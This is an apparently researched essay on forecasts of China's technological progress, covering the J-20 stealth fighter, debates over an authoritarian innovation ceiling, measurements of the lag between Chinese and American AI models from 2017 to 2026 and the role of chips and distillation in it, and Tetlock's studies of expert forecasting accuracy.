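American forecasts about stealth fighters are easier to check, because officials gave numbers and years. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates wanted to stop buying the F-22, America's most advanced fighter, after 187 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn't Get the Memo* reports that in June he said China would have no stealth aircraft in 2020 and "a few hundred" in 2025. Inside Defense quoted a July speech in Chicago in which he again said none by 2020, but only "a handful" by 2025, compared with about 1,700 American ones.

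Later that year, a Chinese air force general said on state television that a new fighter would match or exceed the best jets then flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The J-20 made its first flight on January 11, 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing. On his way there, he had told reporters that China might be "somewhat further ahead" than US intelligence had predicted. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the director of naval intelligence said the United States had underestimated how fast China was progressing. In February, Gates said the first flight had come six months to a year earlier than intelligence had estimated and gave the Senate new figures, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Reasonably Good Shape*.

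| Forecast | Chinese stealth fighters in 2020 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, June 2009 | 0 | "A few hundred" |
| Gates, July 2009 | 0 | "A handful" |
| US intelligence, February 2011 | About 50 | "Maybe a couple of hundred" |
| Outcome | About 50 | About 300 |

The outcomes are estimates from *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a study by the London defence think tank RUSI, and count only the J-20 fighter. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the aircraft entered service in late 2016. A specialist told Newdick that China's air force had probably received about 500 by mid-2026.

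Gates's June figure for 2025 was right, but the one he gave in July was far too low. The 2011 estimate was accurate for 2020 and about a third too low for 2025. Most of the remaining error came from the growth in factory output, from about 20 J-20s a year in 2020 to about 120 a year by late 2025. If production had stayed at 20 a year, the fleet would have reached only about 150 in 2025.

Gates was describing the progress of one weapons programme and made no general claim about autocracies, so his error is not a direct test of the innovation ceiling. The J-20 shows how quickly China could close a gap in a technology that no other country would sell it, but it does not prove that China can lead. The aircraft entered service eleven years after the F-22 and at first flew with Russian engines.

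### Lind's explanation

Lind (2025) argues in *Autocracy 2.0* that the forecast failed because China's leaders escaped the king's dilemma through "smart authoritarianism", which combines firm political control with selective economic openness. They learned some of this approach from Singapore, where one party has governed a high-tech economy for more than sixty years.

She answers the four obstacles in turn. The Party censors by slowing access to unwelcome material and burying it under other content, which annoys people less than a ban and leaves most useful information within reach. Scientists, students and businesspeople could travel and join global research networks. Universities, private firms and commercial media had room to work under Party supervision. Stable economic policy reassured investors who might have worried about weak property rights, and foreign companies brought technology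 with them. China built universities good enough that talented students no longer had to leave, and it now produces more science and engineering doctorates than any other country. Some of those who left have come back, including the founder behind the $5.6 billion drug deal, who trained in Canada and the United States and returned in 2008.

Repression changed too, as cameras, facial recognition and other surveillance let the police stop dissent early. The state now rarely has to use violence that would frighten investors and scientists. Lind says this repression is still brutal, and that smart authoritarians knowingly give up some growth to stay in power. She compares them to sailors who constantly adjust the sail. Xi's crackdown on technology companies from 2020 destroyed a great deal of wealth, and the government has eased off since 2023.

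The sailing comparison makes the theory hard to test, because tightening and loosening are both part of the model and so neither can count against it. Shambaugh's theory of decay had the same problem. The theory also risks being circular, since if autocracies are called "smart" because they innovate, smart autocracies will innovate by definition. A fair test would classify governments by their policies first and check their technology ten years later. Lind does name one warning sign in advance. The Party relies on blunt internal reports to know what is happening, and she has heard that these are becoming more flattering.

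In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, Bequelin (2026) doubts that one formula can explain China's rise. He points to good timing in the age of globalization, a huge home market and a large entrepreneurial diaspora. China's modernization resembles that of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments ranged from democratic to autocratic. He also questions whether "low-intensity repression" fits a system that includes the crackdown in Xinjiang, which the United Nations has said may amount to crimes against humanity.

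His review also offers a partial defense of the forecasters. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the economists most associated with the idea that growth needs inclusive institutions, wrote in 2019 that innovation is "much harder" under a despotic state, but they did not claim it was impossible. Their theory predicted a disadvantage, which popular writers turned into a limit on how far such a state could advance.

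### Inventing without spreading

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both sides of this argument focus too much on invention. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that long-run growth depends more on how widely a country's firms adopt a technology than on who invents it. By one estimate, 93% of the productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists, and analysts who counted its inventions overestimated it.

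To measure the difference, he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), into two groups. He then averaged each country's world rank within each group, so a lower average is better.

| | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China nearly matched the United States at producing new technology but was far behind at spreading it, which Ding calls a "diffusion deficit". For example, he notes that more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over double the Chinese rate.

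Ding finds that China invents well but adopts technology slowly, which reverses Wadhwa's earlier argument that it was good at adopting and adapting technology but could not invent. The two claims can't both be true of the same period, but they were made ten years apart.

The evidence for a diffusion deficit has weaknesses. Some of the innovation indicators cover only a country's top three universities or companies, which favours large countries. Ding chose how to group the indicators. His data run from 2015 to 2021, before electric cars became common in China. He also said that diffusion matters more for economic growth than for military power, where being first with a technology may count for more.

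Economists who doubt that China's technology will make it rich use a similar argument. Magnus (2025), in *China's innovation paradox*, describes the successful companies as islands of excellence. The industries that Xi calls "new productive forces" made up about 13% of GDP in 2022, while over 80% of the economy was sluggish. If productivity grew by 6% a year in the leading 13% and by 0.5% elsewhere, overall productivity would grow by only about 1.2% a year (0.13 × 6 + 0.87 × 0.5). World-leading industries can therefore coexist with weak overall growth for a long time.

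Magnus cites a 1987 prediction that Japan would achieve growing supremacy in semiconductors, robotics and biotechnology. Japan's share of the world economy has since shrunk greatly. Its slowdown supports the narrower point that technology alone doesn't rescue an economy with other problems, but it isn't evidence that authoritarian politics limits growth, because Japan was a democracy.

China's successes have also been expensive. Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told the Stanford conference that government revenue had fallen by about seven percentage points of GDP since 2015 as resources went to industrial priorities. Deeply indebted local governments still build showy technology parks. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the record a "bumpy success". Commercial aviation received more state investment than any other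 industry, but its airliner still depends heavily on foreign technology. In some successful industries, firms compete so hard that they make almost no profit.

A country can be wasteful and still lead in technology, so this waste does not show that an authoritarian state could not lead. The waste does make the lead more expensive, and it may explain why households have gained so little from that lead.

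### Which measures would reveal a ceiling

Part of the disagreement comes from how innovation is measured. Lind says that China has excelled at process innovation, or better ways of making things, but has been weaker at invention. Magnus says its strengths lie more in products than in processes. Given this disagreement, a single ranking is unlikely to settle how innovative China is.

Patent counts are among the worst measures of technological leadership. China was heading for 2 million applications a year by 2015, but most were for a weaker type of patent that officials check only for formalities. Patents granted abroad are a better measure because foreign examiners have no reason to please Beijing. Counts of scientific papers have the same problem, and citations by other scientists are more informative.

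The Global Innovation Index placed China tenth in 2025, ahead of Germany, Japan and France. WIPO warns in its *GII 2025 results* (2025) that changes in method affect comparisons between years. The index also combines very different measures, so it is more useful to look at inputs and outputs separately. Magnus reports that China ranked 25th for inputs, which include the quality of its institutions, and eighth for outputs. Gupta and Wang had found the opposite in 2013, with impressive inputs and poor results. If authoritarian rule limited innovation, rising research spending should produce little, as they described. The outputs include patents, so part of the improvement may be inflated.

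WIPO also ranks the world's leading clusters of research and invention. In 2026 China had 25 of the top 100 and the United States had 20, according to IPWatchdog's *China Outshines U.S. With More Top Innovation Clusters* (2026). China has about four times as many people, so it would have about 80 clusters if it had as many per person as the United States.

Market share is hard to fake, but it doesn't measure invention. A country could make 80% of the world's solar panels with cheap loans, large factories and technology invented elsewhere. High market shares therefore disprove the claim that Chinese firms can't compete, without showing that they can originate new technology.

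A more direct test would measure the delay between a technology's first appearance anywhere and its first Chinese version. If there is a ceiling, the delay should shrink as China catches up, then level off above zero. If there is no ceiling, Chinese firms should sometimes come first, as DJI nearly did with consumer drones. The sums that foreign companies pay for Chinese inventions are another good measure, because the buyers lose money if an invention is worthless. The drug deals are therefore stronger evidence against a ceiling than any ranking, though they cover only one industry and many of the drugs still have to pass their final trials.

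## Forecasts of Chinese AI, 2017 to 2026

Outsiders can measure how far China trails in artificial intelligence by giving American and Chinese models the same tests. The usual measure is frontier lag, the time between the release of a leading AI model and the release of the first Chinese model that matches it. Until about 2021, prominent Western forecasters expected China to catch up or pull ahead. In 2023 many thought it was years behind, and in July 2026 some Western commentators declared the gap closed.

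### 2017 to 2021: China as the coming leader

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ding said in a 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, that many Western observers assumed from the plan that China was already a leader. Prominent figures called the plan a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

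The best-known forecast came from Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business, in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Stephen Roach, an economist who taught at Yale, summarized the book in Project Syndicate as arguing that America's advantage in discovering new algorithms was about to give way to China's advantage in applying them to large amounts of data. China had hundreds of millions of internet users and weak privacy rules, so its companies could collect more data.

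In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by the US Congress, warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if trends continued. It cited China's data, research papers and government support. The commission was asking Congress for more money, which gave it a reason to stress the danger. The decade ends in 2031, so it is too early to judge the warning.

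Both forecasts suited the AI of their time. In 2018 companies mainly used AI to recommend products, recognize faces and assess loans, and a company with more customers could train better systems for those jobs. Language models learn mostly from books, websites and computer code, which American companies could gather just as easily. Lee also thought the important discoveries had already been made, but the method behind ChatGPT came later.

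### 2023: China as a distant follower

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding published an article in *Foreign Affairs* that called China's AI prowess an illusion and reported an estimate that its language models were two or three years behind. Toner worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board. Some Americans feared that regulating AI at home would let China pass the United States. According to CSET's summary, Toner thought this fear was overblown, partly because Chinese language models relied heavily on American research and technology.

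Ding's own estimate was shorter. He had co-written *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a review of 26 Chinese models, and found that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. He gave several reasons in the interview:

- Labs such as OpenAI could experiment freely, while the best Chinese labs belonged to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and had to meet targets for making money. They invested in a new kind of model only after Americans had proved that it worked.
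- None of the 26 models used anything like reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings steer further training. Ding thought this method mattered more to ChatGPT's success than size did.
- Chinese companies must censor their own services, and a chatbot can say almost anything, so Ding expected them to concentrate on business software instead.

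Roach argued more broadly that censorship left China's leaders with a dilemma, because they had counted on the country's data to give it an advantage, but language models benefit from the free flow of ideas. This applied the general argument about an innovation ceiling to language models.

The other reason for pessimism about China was that the US government had banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to the country in October 2022. Gordon (2025) writes in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead* that China in 2023 "appeared to be doomed to fall far behind". The Chinese government had spent years restraining the country's technology companies, and new Chinese models did worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese. Since better models had usually needed more computing power, some people expected the chip controls to hold China back for years.

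### DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, released only a few months earlier. Investors reacted by selling American technology shares, which lost more than $1 trillion in value. Ding told Gordon that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong," referring to China's ability to make such breakthroughs. He thought the gap had visibly begun to close in autumn 2024.

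The way DeepSeek succeeded partly supports Ding's reasoning. The company was an offshoot of a hedge fund and had no venture capital investors, so it was free of the commercial targets that he thought constrained Chinese labs. But he had not expected any Chinese lab to be free of them, and Alibaba and ByteDance, which do have commercial targets, also released strong models.

DeepSeek said that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $6 million, a figure that leaves out earlier experiments and staff. Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a rough guess. It also considers many claims about how cheap R1 was overstated.

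R1 was also a weak test of the chip controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to stay just within the export limits set in October 2022. Washington banned its export to China a year later, but DeepSeek already had its supply. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was no obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", so the controls constrained his company.

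### How to measure the lag

The simplest method measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 when it came out on March 25, 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 on July 25, a lag of four months. By this method, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. American companies developed every model that set a new high.

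The 2023 estimate put Chinese models two or three years behind. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so on that estimate no Chinese model would have matched it before March 2025. The longest lag on Epoch's list is 14 months, which implies that one did so by May 2024. The estimate therefore overstated the lag by at least ten months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school examinations, called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

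p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a task. In its April 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times better odds, so it would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI (2026) judged that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

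All these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the American frontier was at the level of today's best Chinese model. A forward-looking lag measures how long China will need to reach today's frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a Substack analysis, points out that the forward lag is a forecast and more uncertain. It is also more useful for policy, and it can be much longer. For Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July 2026, the analysis estimated a backward lag of about five months. But it projected that China would need eleven months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected customers that April.

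The backward lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a month every month until China releases a new leading model. If a model is five months behind on the day of its release and the next one comes six months later, the lag averages about eight months over that period. Headlines usually appear on release day, when the lag is shortest.

### Why the 2026 estimates disagree

Estimates published in 2026 put the lag at anywhere from a few weeks to eight months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, and eight months behind on CAISI's.

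V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on mathematics contests, close to the best American models, but these tests no longer distinguish between strong models. It did much worse on two tests whose questions are not public, so its makers could not prepare for them. On one, which involves translating programs into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the other, which consists of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%.

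CAISI's independence is open to question because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had used an earlier evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which DeepSeek had no reason to do.

When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at building web pages, and analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, spoke of a gap of "weeks". The analysis by scaling01 attributes such estimates to the choice of tests. Moonshot published 35 test results, 24 of them on images or agent tasks and none on hacking or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the popular Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to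 agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score, which accounts for how hard each test is.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested only cybersecurity skills and found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed like American models released four to seven months earlier (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese.

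| Source | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Leading models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek's own tests, April 2026 | V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity |
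| scaling01, July 2026, Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is much harder to interpret. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to a machine-written digest in Caixin Global, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The figure comes from ratings based on people's votes between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had about 40 fewer. On this kind of scale, a 40-point lead means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. The same votes would fit equally well if every model had 1,000 more points, but the gap would then be 1.6%.

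Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3%. But in December *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), from EconoTimes, reported that Moonshot's newer model scored 46 or 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, a gap of about 20%. It also said that, by another index, the model had reached the level of an unnamed American model within 93 days. Converting any of these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

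Even a correct estimate of the lag in months is a poor measure of how much the gap matters. By scaling01's figures, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. A model five months behind the frontier handles tasks less than half as long as the frontier's, and one eight months behind handles tasks about a quarter as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability.

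Public release dates may also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview at least six weeks before its limited release. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than any figure in the table.

### Compute, copying and distillation

Chinese labs have stayed this close with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's newsletter examined three ways a poorer lab might make up the difference.

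The lab could find better methods than its rivals. DeepSeek found several, but richer labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices.

It could also copy methods that others had shown to work. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with much less computing power. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, which is not far below the shortest lag Epoch has measured.

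The third way is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI thinks it might cut the computing needed several times over, though not tenfold. A fourfold saving would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to two and a half times. A lab doesn't need many answers, since researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

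Distillation can't transfer all of a large model's abilities to a much smaller one, though. A model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), distilled from R1, solved 73% of a set of contest mathematics problems, close to R1's 80%. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in real work.

Kimi K3's uneven results fit this pattern. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% on a test of writing attacks on a web browser's software, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. American companies restrict their models' help with hacking, so there may be less to copy. This is a guess, and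 CAISI cautions that the score rests on one test with 41 tasks.

There is good evidence that Chinese labs distil American models, but less evidence of how much they gain. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and so has an interest in the accusation, but the Reuters review relied on Chinese documents.

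Chinese labs also got round the chip controls by renting computers abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed an American licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that offers Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

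That threshold is low. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. By Epoch AI's estimate, V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so 750 chips would need

3.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds, or about four months

The same chips would need more than fifty years to train Grok 4, an American model from 2025, based on Epoch AI's rough estimate of its size. Under the new limit, Chinese labs could still train models like those of 2024, but not the largest ones.

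### Which links held

None of these forecasters gave a probability, but each forecast depended on a particular advantage or handicap, and we can check what happened to it.

| Link | Who relied on it | What they expected | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Lee; the 2021 commission | More users and looser privacy rules would put China ahead | Little help with language models |
| State support and research papers | The 2021 commission | Both would carry China past the United States | China leads in highly cited papers, but has not led in models |
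| Talent and company targets | Ding | Chinese labs would imitate, not pioneer | Right about pioneering, wrong about how quickly they would follow |
| Censorship | Roach; Ding | It would burden chatbots and slow progress | Little visible cost to ability |
| Compute | Supporters of chip controls | China would fall years behind | Behind by months, possibly longer from now on |
| American research and model outputs | Toner, Xiao and Ding | Dependence would keep China well behind | Dependence helped China stay close |

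The sceptics of 2023 were right that Chinese labs depended on American discoveries, since American labs produced the methods behind ChatGPT and the first reasoning model. The sceptics were also right that the United States was ahead and that observers overrate each new Chinese model. Ding's example of an overrated model was Wu Dao 2.0, which people once took as a sign of coming Chinese dominance but nobody talked about by 2023. Kimi K3 was much better than Wu Dao, but the announcement that it had erased America's lead was premature by several months.

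Their largest error was to assume that dependence meant a long lag. A follower that can read the leader's papers, use its models and hire researchers who know its methods doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, so its lag may shrink to little more than the time it takes to copy and train. Dependence makes the follower vulnerable if the leader cuts off access, but in 2023 most of that access was still open.

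Ding's forecast that censorship would lead companies to avoid chatbots for the public failed more clearly. DeepSeek's app topped the download charts, and Tencent offered DeepSeek's model to the more than one billion users of its WeChat app. The models do censor themselves, as CAISI found when it evaluated DeepSeek in 2025. That restricts what they say about Tiananmen but seems to do little harm to their mathematics or programming. Ding correctly predicted that the government would soften its draft rules on training data.

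He also said that Chinese companies could not benefit from the faster spread that open-source development brings. Within two years, according to Gordon, the ten best language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, were all trained on Alibaba's models. Releasing models openly let Chinese labs learn from one another as well as from Americans.

Chip controls are harder to judge because nobody knows what China would have done with more chips. China's lag of about half a year could mean that the controls barely worked or that they stopped it from catching up. The economist Keyu Jin told Gordon that the restrictions had "mobilized the entire nation to go after the cutting edge", so they may even have helped China's chip industry in the long run. But Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, said the gap with America might be widening. He could gain government support by exaggerating the gap, though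 he also has less reason than most to understate his own company's progress.

The forecast that chip export controls would keep China years behind has been wrong so far. The effect of the controls builds up slowly, because Chinese companies had time to stockpile chips and rent others abroad. Meanwhile, American companies were building much larger data centres.

### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasts became more pessimistic in November 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described companies losing access to both rented chips and American models' answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, which is close to the lag CAISI measured in the spring.

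The more specific forecasts come from unnamed Reuters sources, who said that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip to early 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost its overseas computing entirely, the time between its major models could grow from six months to twelve or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Other things being equal, a model that starts five months behind and has no successor for a year trails by an average of eleven months over that year.

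That would apply to China as a whole only if no other Chinese company filled the gap. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China's strength lies in dozens of capable labs rather than a few champions. Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, which the new American rule does not cover. In November 2025, CAISI noted that more Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. But many of these labs relied on the same foreign chips and American models, so cutting off both could slow several of them at once.

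Epoch AI forecast in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six between April and June, and the British estimate for cybersecurity fell too. These are small changes over a short period, and the new restrictions tend to widen the gap.

The projection by scaling01 is easier to score because it gives a measure, a date and a range. It projects that a Chinese model will reach 161 on the ECI, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, in March 2027, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The true range is wider, because the band covers uncertainty about the trend line but not the chance that new rules will break the trend. If a Chinese model reaches 161 before the end of 2026, that would suggest the projection underestimated China's progress. If none has done so by the end of 2027,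 supporters of chip controls will have much better evidence than they had in 2023.

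## How country experts, generalists and statistical models compare as forecasters

China specialists, generalists and statistical models have all made both good and bad forecasts about China. Shambaugh had studied the Party for decades when he said its endgame had begun. Pritchett and Summers, who are not China specialists, came close to China's actual growth rate with a simple regression. One country's record is too short to show which kind of forecaster does better, so researchers have compared them on thousands of questions about many countries.

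### Tetlock's 284 experts

In the best-known comparison, which took almost twenty years, Philip Tetlock asked 284 political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts for the probabilities of future events. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth being below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, divided ten points among the three outcomes. They made about 28,000 predictions.

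Tetlock scored the forecasters on calibration and on discrimination, or giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the results on a scale where the average expert scores 0 and higher is better.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Formal statistical models | 0.07 |
| Extending the recent trend in each case, cautiously | 0.035 |
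| Extending the recent trend in each case, aggressively | 0.025 |
| "Foxes" | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| "Hedgehogs" | −0.025 |
| Guessing from recent base rates | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The average expert barely beat random guessing. The formal models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

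Among simple rules, guessing from recent base rates did worse than guessing at random, but extending the trend in each case beat the experts. Someone extending the trend in 1995 would have predicted that China would keep its one-party rule and fast growth, and would have been right about both for the next fifteen years.

Tetlock borrowed the terms "foxes" and "hedgehogs" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, and foxes combine many smaller ones. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, write that hedgehogs were far more likely than foxes to call an outcome certain or impossible. Hedgehogs also changed their views less when an outcome surprised them, by 19% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, compared with 59% for foxes.

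Specialists did no better in their own field than experts from other fields. Years of experience and access to classified information made no measurable difference to accuracy, and famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, that people generally overestimated the chance of change, and specialists did so more than non-specialists. Specialist knowledge made "foxes", who draw on many ideas, more accurate, but it made "hedgehogs", who rely on one theory, less accurate. A hedgehog who knows a great deal about China may therefore be a worse guide than an outsider.

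Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether any well-known China forecasters took part.

### Were the questions unfair to experts?

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2007), objected that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers, which experts would have got right and random guessers would often have got wrong. He also grouped the possible answers into sensible ranges, which kept random guessers from choosing absurd ones, such as growth of a million per cent. In the one comparison with ordinary people, psychology students at Berkeley did far worse than both the experts and the random guessers.

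Caplan is right that the study doesn't support ignoring experts in favour of amateurs. But his objection is weaker against the comparison with statistical rules, which did better than the experts on the same questions.

The experts were also at a disadvantage because they were filling in a survey, with no prize for accuracy and no public embarrassment for mistakes. Some hedgehogs complained that the questions did not cover a long enough period for the big trends they predicted to appear. Collins reports Tetlock's reply that the hedgehogs held conflicting theories, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. Likewise, Rowen's and Chang's theories about China's future can't both be right.

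### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock also asked forecasters about the more distant future, and nobody could fully score their answers until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list, and also judged the likelihood of 40 possible secessions and border changes.

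A specialist was someone who had worked on the subject professionally. There were 15 specialists on nuclear weapons across the two years and 9 on borders. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Question | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
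| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual frequency of change, which no forecaster could have known. People still beat it over 10 and 25 years. Nuclear specialists clearly beat non-specialists. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test weapons (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9% to the others, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage on borders.

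Tetlock and his co-authors suggest that the science of building a nuclear bomb is better understood than the politics of changing a border. They also think a forecaster could have done well by asking whether each country had an active weapons programme, whether it feared for its survival, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions stop it. Nuclear specialists seem to have known to ask these questions.

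China appears in the study only in four border questions, about India, Russia, Taiwan and Vietnam. The researchers counted none of these borders as having changed by 2022, but they knew the Indian case was open to dispute. When they recoded it as a change, the average score on the 25-year border questions worsened from 0.15 to 0.17. That is enough to recover roughly what the forecasters had predicted. If they gave the change an average probability *p*, recoding one question of 40 raises the average score by

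(1 − 2*p*) / 40 ≈ 0.02, so *p* ≈ 10%

Because the published scores are rounded, *p* could be anywhere from 0 to about 30%. The Russian case is also debatable, because the question covered changes made by negotiation, and in 2008 Russia handed China about 170 square kilometres of river islands under a 2004 agreement.

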